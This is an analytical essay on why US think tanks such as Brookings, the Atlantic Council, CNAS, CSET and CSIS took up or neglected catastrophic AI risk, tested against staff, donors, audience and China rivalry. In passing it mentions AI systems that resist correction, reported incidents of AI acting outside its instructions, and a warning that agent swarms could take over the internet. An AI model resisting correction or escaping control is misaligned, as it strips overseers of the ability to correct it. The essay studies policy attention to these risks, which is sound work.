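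*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of why chances to influence policy are rare. In this theory, policy changes substantially only when three things coincide: people are paying attention to a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and policymakers have the motive and opportunity to adopt it. Most of these "windows of opportunity" close before anyone uses them. Attention may not last unless policymakers know that a solution exists, so they can turn away from a huge problem with no agreed remedy to a smaller one that comes with a draft amendment.

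Kingdon thought that experts mostly worked apart from politicians and influenced them slowly, by changing the general climate of ideas. Rich disagreed, because he found that many think-tank experts had joined the political fight. In early 2002, as Congress prepared to renew its welfare law, the *Washington Post* referred to four think tanks, including Brookings, twelve times on the subject, and to four universities with well-known welfare scholars only twice. These counts are very small, but they illustrate the difference. On Kingdon's view, a Brookings scholar could write about a danger twenty years away and let the idea spread, but on Rich's, colleagues with something to contribute to next month's vote would get most of the attention.

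### Three AI problems in 2021

If scholars follow this norm, we would expect them to neglect a subject until someone in government can act on it, and to write more about it soon afterward. The table tests this prediction for 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT.

| | Lending software that rejects Black applicants | Sales of advanced chips to China | An AI system that escapes its developers' control |
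|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act? | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and financial regulators | The Commerce Department | No agency had clear power over the training or release of a model |
| Which law applied? | Laws on credit discrimination, credit reports and unfair business practices | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | None written for the purpose |
| Which committee would hold a hearing? | House Financial Services | House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking | None obvious, though House Science oversaw research and technical standards |
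| What could a two-page brief recommend? | Make lenders test their models for discriminatory effects | Extend existing controls to more chips and chipmaking tools | Pay for research, and ask for tests that hardly anyone knew how to design |

Writing about biased lending had plenty of readers in spring 2021. On April 19 the FTC warned that selling or using racially biased algorithms broke the law, according to EPIC's *FTC* (2021). Wiley's *FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement* listed the relevant statutes: the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Section 5 of the FTC Act. Less than three weeks later, a House task force on AI held a hearing on racism in housing and finance (House Committee on Financial Services, *Equitable Algorithms*, 2021). Bill Foster, who chaired the task force, opened the hearing, according to JD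 Supra. One witness, Stephen Hayes, explained how rigorous testing could prevent discriminatory effects, according to his law firm, Relman Colfax (2021). Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings had given the Financial Services Committee written testimony on algorithmic bias two years earlier.

Proposals on chip exports also had an obvious audience. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) recounts how the first Trump administration had already stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. A brief only had to propose the next step to officials already using their powers. The Biden administration took that step in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them.

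No official had a comparable job dealing with loss of control. The FTC might have punished a company after its system injured consumers, but it could not have inspected a model before release or delayed its training. A brief proposing that Congress create these powers would first have had to explain what inspectors should look for.

The subject also did badly on a checklist by the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, which the Brookings report *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) sets out. The checklist covers who has authority to act, how people understand the problem, how severe it seems and how directly it affects decision-makers. Extinction would affect every decision-maker, but few of them expected it. By contrast, a member of Congress could easily meet a voter whom a lender had turned down.

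Still, the norm made loss of control harder to write about, not impossible. There was one opportunity in 2021. Congress had told NIST, the federal standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in July the agency asked for public comments. A Brookings scholar could have written two pages arguing that the framework should cover systems that resist correction.

### What changed once officials had something to do

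Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the new AI Safety Institute at NIST gave scholars practical questions to answer, such as which models developers should report to the government, how the institute should test them, and how much money it needed. Trump revoked the order, but the institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, recommended a budget for the center of about $50 million to $100 million a year. He was testifying to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Nobody could have made that recommendation in 2021, because the center did not exist yet.

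The timing at Brookings partly fits the prediction. Its September 2023 debate on extinction came before Biden's order, but the keynote speaker was a congressman who had introduced one bill on catastrophic AI risks and was drafting another. The July 2025 essay on existential risk fits less well, because Brookings published it after governments had lost interest. But any official could immediately follow the essay's advice to concentrate on more urgent harms.

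The Atlantic Council had the same order, institute and summits to write about, yet its president, Frederick Kempe, did not turn to catastrophic danger until the Mythos model appeared in April 2026. Giving officials something to do was evidently not enough by itself to prompt him to write about it. Kempe's column contains the best single piece of evidence that audience mattered. He reported that finance officials visiting the council were raising Mythos with him in private, so his readers were already worried when he wrote. But Mythos was also major news, and he might have written about it anyway.

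### Testimony, quick reactions and commissions

A congressional committee chooses the subject of a hearing before it chooses the witnesses. On April 16, 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings testified alongside Mahmood at a House Select Committee on China hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". John Moolenaar, the chairman, began with chip smuggling and a $2.5 billion criminal case, according to the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026).

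Chan's testimony to the committee covered more of Chinese AI than its title suggested. It described Chinese laboratories getting more out of fewer chips, releasing free models to win users, and putting AI into factories and robots. Chan supported export controls but called them "only partial solutions", since Chinese chipmakers were already filling the gap. Nvidia alone had 90 per cent or more of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 domestic chips had nearly 41 per cent.

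Chan wanted Washington to put most of its effort into progress at home. His main recommendations were faster permits for power lines and data centres, incentives for companies to release open American models, and computing power for university researchers. Each involved a department or a budget that Congress could change.

Chan gave AI safety three paragraphs near the end, roughly a tenth of his testimony. He warned of cyberattacks, deepfakes and biological weapons, but did not discuss a system escaping human control. He also warned that an attacker could avoid detection by spreading requests across American and Chinese models and exploiting the gaps between companies' safeguards, a danger that members focused on China might miss. He therefore suggested common safety protocols with China and a channel for sharing information about suspicious use.

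The hearing's subject probably influenced that balance, but Chan studies Chinese industry and might have written much the same for another audience. He also proposed cooperation with China at a hearing about Chinese theft, so a witness can go beyond what a committee asks.

The members mostly brought the discussion back to competition. Representative André Carson called Mythos too dangerous for public release, then asked whether China would take the same precautions with such a model. But Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about safety rules, and Chan agreed with Mahmood that the center at Commerce mattered.

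Six days later, another House committee passed a package of export-control bills, including one aimed at the theft of AI models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). Moolenaar wanted to stop Chinese companies from using distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Chan had also covered distillation. A scholar who wrote about it that April could hope legislators would use the work within days.

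Quick-reaction pieces tie scholars even more closely to events. For the Atlantic Council's *Experts react* series, editors collect short comments on something that has just happened. In three weeks of late 2025, the series covered Iraq's election, a death sentence for the former prime minister of Bangladesh and Trump's national security strategy. Editors have no occasion to cover a danger that builds slowly until somebody signs an order about it or something goes wrong.

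Brookings' technology podcast, TechTank, sometimes works the same way. Darrell West and Turner Lee devoted *What to make of the new AI Roadmap* to a plan from a bipartisan group of senators. But nine consecutive episodes from around the start of 2026 were less tied to Congress. Two were about data centres, and others covered AI at universities, older people's use of the internet and a flight around the moon. None of their descriptions mentions catastrophic risk. The hosts did not need a pending bill to discuss a subject that interested them, so the norm cannot be the whole reason they left out catastrophic risk.

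A commission may need legislators' cooperation from the start. Four members of Congress were honorary co-chairs of the Atlantic Council's AI commission, which gave the commission a reason to prefer proposals that Congress could enact, such as a spending target or a new visa.

### Helen Toner on rigour and relevance

Even Helen Toner, who comes from the AI safety community and used to sit on OpenAI's board, defended much of this norm in a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. She was then interim head of Georgetown's CSET, whose staff look for the policymakers who need their research, brief them and help their teams with legislation. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment abroad, CSET asked whether officials had the information to enforce them. Its simple explanation of terms such as "generative AI" directly influenced an agency's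 wording in an important policy document.

Toner attributed CSET's limited work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly to a lack of evidence. There had been a "giant gulf" between the systems researchers could test and the hypothetical ones people worried about, and most of her colleagues did not expect AGI soon. By 2025 she thought the gulf had narrowed enough for researchers to study current models and extrapolate from them. She was also hiring someone to work on frontier AI.

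Her account makes the audience explanation harder to test, because loss of control became easier to study around the time governments set up institutes to deal with it. A scholar who took up the subject in 2024 might have been responding to better evidence, a new audience or both.

Toner also said the usual methods would fail if AI automated its own research and made ten years of progress in six months, because a government would not have time to appoint a commission, read its report and debate it in the next session. She thought slower, uneven progress was more likely. But waiting for a bill before writing is safe only if AI moves no faster than Congress, so her point is still a serious problem for anyone who works that way.

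### Whether think tanks can set the agenda

Think tanks also claim to bring new problems to governments' attention, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for a bill. Galston (2016), in *The changing relationship between government and policy scholarship*, wrote that Brookings works to raise awareness of "previously ignored issues" and to shape the public agenda. In December 1947 a Senate committee asked Brookings how to organise the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, and a team replied within three weeks. Such direct requests had since become less frequent, which made shaping the agenda more important and led Galston to recommend "strategic patience".

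Both institutions also publish on distant problems. Brookings economists write about the federal debt decades from now, and the Atlantic Council publishes forecasts of the coming decade. They could have looked as far ahead when writing about advanced AI.

The best reply is that many distant problems already have officials who can act on them. The trustees of Social Security, the American public pension system, publish projections for the next 75 years, and Congress can change taxes or benefits today. A scholar writing about pensions in 2070 therefore has a reader who can act now, whereas a scholar writing in 2021 about loss of control had no such reader. Galston also acknowledged that the demand for rapid, measurable results was bound to frustrate both donors and researchers, which makes patient work harder to sustain.

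That reply helps explain why scholars neglected the subject, but it is a weak justification. Kingdon thought people had to prepare solutions before policymakers wanted them, because attention moves on faster than anyone can design a policy. As Cairney and Zahariadis put it, advocates develop widely accepted solutions "in anticipation of future problems". CSET, for example, was writing about chip controls in 2020, two years before the Biden administration's restrictions. A think tank that took Kingdon seriously would have worked on rules for frontier models in 2021, so that officials could use them in 2023. Korinek and Balwit's alignment paper was a start, but it offered a way of thinking about the problem more than a rule an agency could adopt.

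Public alarm might not have created an audience either. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that social media attention to AI in general and to its economic effects led to attention in Congress, but attention to its ethical implications did not. Members of Congress were becoming more interested in AI ethics, but apparently not because of what the public was posting. If they responded to public concern about extinction as they did to public concern about ethics, a think tank could have alarmed the public without getting Congress's attention.

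### The fear of looking unserious

Before 2023, a scholar who wrote about AI wiping out humanity risked ridicule as well as irrelevance. Even a practical request, such as asking NIST in 2021 to consider systems that resist correction, might have embarrassed the person who made it. A tenured professor can survive ridicule more easily than a think tank, which Rich thought ultimately depends on people believing its research.

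Some evidence suggests that this fear was real. John Allen blamed Hollywood for such worries in 2020, and Dan Hendrycks later said that many worried academics had been afraid to speak. Testimony from a Brookings or Atlantic Council scholar who had avoided the subject out of embarrassment would be much stronger evidence.

New subjects can seem slightly ridiculous even when nobody mentions extinction. Toner recalled that when CSET's founders proposed a whole organisation for emerging technology and national security, people asked whether they meant "like, four people". Her interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said funders would once have laughed at the idea, though presidents later posted about it all the time.

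The extinction statement of May 2023 made catastrophic risk more respectable because scholars could now cite its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of leading AI laboratories. The worry no longer seemed confined to philosophers and film-makers. Less than four months later, Brookings hosted a debate on the subject.

Such fears did not become respectable everywhere, though, and Adam Thierer still mocked them at that debate. The statement also contained no policy proposal. A scholar could now raise extinction with an official more comfortably, but still needed something to ask the official to do.

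Some of the embarrassment later shifted from the subject itself to forecasts about it. In 2025 Toner preferred the term "frontier AI" to AGI, which she called "messy and contested", and she ruled out a paper predicting AGI by 2027. It had become respectable to study what current models can do, but not to predict when superhuman AI would arrive. By September 2026 the leaders of the biggest laboratories were asking for a slowdown, and a Washington think tank would have looked less serious if it had ignored the danger.

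## Testing the explanations against other think tanks

Several other think tanks advised the same officials and followed the same technology as Brookings and the Atlantic Council, but some took up catastrophic AI risk years earlier. Comparing these institutions rules out the simplest versions of several explanations. It can't single out one cause, because the cases are few and differ in many ways.

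### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When the framing should change | Which institutions should differ | Should authors inside one institution differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound judgement | When evidence about AI changes, for example after a serious incident | Few, since all of them can read the same evidence | Somewhat, where the evidence is unclear |
| The China threat | When China gets closer to the lead or more hostile | Defence and alliance institutions should stress rivalry more than others | Yes, between China or defence scholars and their colleagues |
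| Staff | After people with different training or interests arrive | Those that employ specialists in frontier AI should write more about its risks | Yes, in line with their backgrounds |
| Donors | After a grant begins or ends | Those with money for work on catastrophic risk should do more of it | Only if they depend on different donors |
| Audience | After officials take up the subject | Few of those that serve the same officials | Only if they write for different officials |

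An explanation that fails one of these predictions could still be part of the truth, since several causes may have worked together.

### Three institutions that took Open Philanthropy's money

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Georgetown's CSET and RAND all advise the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. All three received large sums from Open Philanthropy and worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

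CNAS received the earliest grant, $260,000 from Open Philanthropy in August 2017, so that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, could revise, publish and promote a manuscript on technological risks. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*, Danzig had already drafted the manuscript, and the funder made the grant mainly because it broadly agreed with him. The manuscript became *Technology Roulette*, a report on the risks of losing control of advanced technology. Open Philanthropy later paid Danzig to take the report's ideas to more officials at home and abroad, so its funding widened the audience for ideas he already had.

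CNAS received another $5.1 million in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, and $8.3 million more later. In December 2025, CNAS republished The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which raised the question of whether humanity should try to prevent artificial general intelligence. The article argued that nobody knew whether people could control such a system or survive its arrival.

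Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for the $55 million that launched CSET in January 2019. According to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, national security officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority", and superiority does nothing to prevent accidents. Open Philanthropy also considered CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. Most of the founding team had worked in government, but Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy, where she had handled the 2017 grant to CNAS.

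CSET received another $38.9 million in August 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Its new director, Dewey Murdick, said the funding let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects. But much of CSET's best-known work was about China and computer chips, and Toner later said it had done little on general intelligence because there was little evidence to study. If Open Philanthropy's money had led think tanks to warn of extinction, CSET should have been the first to do so, because it received the most.

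Matheny then became president of RAND, and Open Philanthropy funded RAND as well. It gave $5.5 million in April 2023 for him to spend at his discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and he used it for a training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, part of which Matheny spent on a new center for the study of China. RAND received $2.5 million more in April 2024 and the same amount in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' 2024 and 2025 records. A further $6 million went to its technology and security center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. These gifts total $27 million.

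RAND's work on frontier AI included a report on how to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. VentureBeat reported in early 2024 that Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher, thought AI models could plausibly become important to national security within two years, for instance by helping someone develop biological weapons. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, called the philosophical debates about AI's future a distraction from policy. RAND does not seem to have required Posard to share the funder's priorities.

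These three institutions show that audience alone cannot explain the difference. The same Pentagon official could have read Danzig on losing control of technology in 2018 and, three years later, an Atlantic Council commission's report that gave advanced AI no separate treatment. The comparison also weakens the simplest version of the sound-judgement explanation, since everyone had access to the same evidence. The staff and donor explanations both fit, but these cases cannot show which matters more, because Open Philanthropy chose people who already worried about these risks and then paid for them to hire others. The three cases are also less independent than they look, because Matheny led two of the institutions and Toner was involved in funding the third.

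### Two answers from CSIS

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another large Washington think tank, received a little of the same money. Open Philanthropy gave it $118,307 in September 2020 to plan possible projects on AI accidents, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Strategic and International Studies — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*. In 2022 Open Philanthropy also supported Di Cooke, a CSIS fellow who had worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2023 two other CSIS authors published opposite views on extinction from AI.

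Michael Frank, a senior fellow at CSIS's AI center, wanted Congress to start with existential risk. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* gave three reasons. First, both parties took the risk seriously, and their agreement would erode if Congress began with more divisive problems. Second, even a small chance of extinction deserved attention, as it does with asteroids, which NASA spends $150 million a year finding and tracking. Third, legislators who began with the worst harms would be less likely to over-regulate everything else.

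Frank conceded that there was a "dearth of mature ideas" for limiting the danger, but he suggested requiring large AI companies to appoint a chief safety officer and requiring people who work on the most advanced systems to hold a safety certificate, as in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. He also suggested that Congress could turn companies' own precautions into rules. Microsoft, for example, had limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot because the strangest answers tended to come near the end of long ones.

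James Lewis, who directed the technology programme at CSIS, called the same fears "nonsense with no basis in fact". He compared them to past predictions of famine, overpopulation and the end of oil. He thought nuclear war was the only existential threat that technology had ever created, and that it had led people to expect similar disasters from other inventions.

Lewis's list is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of extinction, but it can't show that all of them are wrong, because nobody would be left to add a correct one. His exception also weakens his case. If one technology could kill hundreds of millions of people, AI might too, depending on what it can do, which he did not examine.

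Frank and Lewis both worked for CSIS and had many of the same readers, so its general donors and audience can't explain why they disagreed about the danger. Differences in judgement can explain it, and differences in background might too.

They agreed more about regulation. Lewis feared that new rules would stifle economies. Frank criticised the European Union's AI Act as too broad and wanted rules that protected innovation. Shortly before, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had told a CSIS audience that "innovation must be our North Star". Their readers may have influenced their recommendations more than their beliefs. Another Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, took Lewis's side in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023). It expected society to hold companies accountable for harm done by their AI, as with any other tool.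 That would work for a faulty product but not for a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

### Whether generalists left the subject to specialists

A generalist think tank might leave catastrophic risk to others because specialists can cover it better. By October 2023 Washington had several new groups that might have covered it, as Matsakis (2023) reported for the news site Semafor in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

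| Group | Early funding | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI | Reduce the risks of frontier AI |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Anonymous donors from technology and finance | Find political solutions to catastrophic risks |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Eric Gastfriend, its co-founder | Become a major influence on AI policy |

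The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch, and news outlets were already reporting its polls. Matsakis linked most of the new groups to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has made preventing an AI catastrophe a priority. She thought lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside that circle.

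The dates fit poorly with this explanation, under which a Brookings editor could have thought catastrophic risk important and still assigned other subjects. The new groups appeared only after ChatGPT, so they cannot explain why Brookings and the Atlantic Council wrote so little about catastrophe before then. Brookings also held its debate on extinction in September 2023, just as these groups were getting started, when, on this explanation, it should have been leaving the subject to them. CSET had existed since 2019 but had not specialised in extinction.

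Think tanks don't usually avoid a subject because others cover it. There were many China specialists, yet most Washington think tanks had adopted a winner-takes-all view of the AI race, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Some older institutions also worked with the newcomers instead of leaving the subject to them. A source told Matsakis that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was coordinating with CNAS.

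The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington science and security organisation, held its meetings on AI risk jointly with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The resulting report, *Converging Risks* (2026), distinguishes three views of AI: an overhyped "mirage", a powerful but manageable "normal technology", and an "autonomous power" that people might lose control of. It analyses the dangers with a standard national security formula, in which risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. An older institution can evidently discuss loss of control in terms its usual readers know.

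Specialists may still have affected the generalists by receiving grants that could otherwise have gone to generalists such as Brookings. Open Philanthropy, which funded specialists, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI by October 2023. It is harder to establish whether editors deliberately avoided the subject, because think tanks rarely publish such decisions. Rejected proposals or planning documents would be better evidence.

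### What happened before each shift

ChatGPT and the extinction statement fit the timing of Brookings' change in 2023 better than new staff or money do. Anton Korinek and the two fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were at Brookings before ChatGPT was released. Korinek's interest in alignment helps explain which part of Brookings took up extinction, but not why it did so that September.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger because many institutions reacted at once. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned on September 12 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies did more to prevent it.

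The Atlantic Council published its experts' reactions by September 14, and Brookings published several pieces that month. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wanted American and Chinese officials to discuss loss of control over AI when they met in September, and cited recent incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their instructions. At Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, Krasodomski argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing.

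These institutions had different staff, donors and politics, and Chatham House was in a different country from the rest. It is very unlikely that they all hired new people or received new grants in the same few weeks. News from the laboratories explains the timing much better.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank and membership organisation in New York, also took up the subject in 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* contrasted the roughly 1,100 existing AI safety researchers with a proposal for hundreds of thousands of people to work on AI and biological safety. CFR also aired doubts about the race with China in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast episode hosted by Lindsay. Graylin, a guest from the Asia Society, rejected the claim that China would race ahead if America slowed down. He pointed out that China already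 checks models before release and had checked more than 700. But those checks partly enforce censorship, so they are weak evidence that China would accept limits on dangerous capabilities.

The China explanation fits these dates worst. In November 2025, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl estimated that Chinese laboratories were about six months behind, down from one or two years not long before. He was speaking with Christopher Chivvis on a Carnegie podcast, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl 2025). If fear of China had determined how think tanks framed AI, the shrinking gap should have made them concentrate more on competition in 2026. Instead, they paid more attention to loss of control. Rivalry with China can explain why the Atlantic Council initially framed AI as a contest, but not why its president began to question that frame.

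The effects of new evidence and official interest are harder to separate, because both grew in 2023 and again in 2026. In 2025, however, governments turned away from existential risk after the Paris summit, although nothing had shown that AI was safer. Think tanks should have written less about catastrophe that year if their audience's interest decided what they covered, and kept writing about it if their own judgement did.

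CNAS and Carnegie both continued their work. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Holden Karnofsky explained that he had left Open Philanthropy for Carnegie to study which AI abilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe and how to detect them early. Open Philanthropy had also given Carnegie $597,717 for research on international AI governance, before its smaller grant in 2025. In the same month as Kahl's interview, Frederick Kempe of the Atlantic Council still treated AI mainly as a race. Kahl also worried about Chinese values in AI models, but he warned of a "race to the bottom" that both countries should avoid.

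This suggests that outside events can start work on catastrophic risk, and that dedicated staff and money keep it going when officials lose interest. A handful of publications isn't enough to prove this, and counting each institution's output before, during and after 2025 would be a much better test.

### Differences inside Brookings

Units within Brookings also differed. The AI initiative's July 2023 panel left out the extinction statement, while Economic Studies invited the statement's organiser to a debate eight weeks later.

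A similar difference appeared in 2025. In February, American and Chinese participants in the talks that Brookings' Foreign Policy program runs with Tsinghua University exchanged definitions of AI risk terms. Members of both delegations also wrote about military AI in a joint publication, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, to which Sisson contributed. In July, Brookings published its essay on existential risk, which advised policymakers to deal with more urgent harms first, partly because researchers had fewer resources. That year, the American delegation treated catastrophic risk as a subject for talks with China, while the essay treated it as a distraction from more pressing work. The two positions were compatible, since people can define a danger and still think it remote.

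All these authors worked under the Brookings name and its rule of academic independence, and Brookings' general donors supported the whole institution. Pressure on all of Brookings therefore can't explain why the authors differed. This counts against the ideas that Meta or Amazon bought silence across the institution and that people across Washington would not listen.

Pressure on individual units could still explain the difference in framing. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the talks with Tsinghua, while the MacArthur Foundation paid the Center for Technology Innovation to work on equity. The group running the talks had diplomats and defence officials in mind, while the Center wrote mostly for people who regulate companies at home. The two groups' staff also had different training. Within each unit, staff, donors and audience all favoured the same framing, so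 the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

### What would separate staff from donors

The comparison between institutions has the same problem. Open Philanthropy gave the most money to people who already shared its concerns, such as Danzig and Matheny, so we can't tell from their later work what the money changed. A think tank that took the money without any earlier interest in those concerns would be a better test. CSIS comes closest, but its planning grant was tiny and paid for exploring possible projects, not for Frank's or Lewis's essay.

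Open Philanthropy's records could provide a fairer test. Carnegie won its 2025 grant through a request for proposals, so there were presumably other applicants, some of whom narrowly missed out. Researchers could compare what the narrow winners and narrow losers published over the next few years. Both groups wanted to do the work, so a large difference between them would show what the money added. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, which would require the names of the applicants Open Philanthropy turned down.
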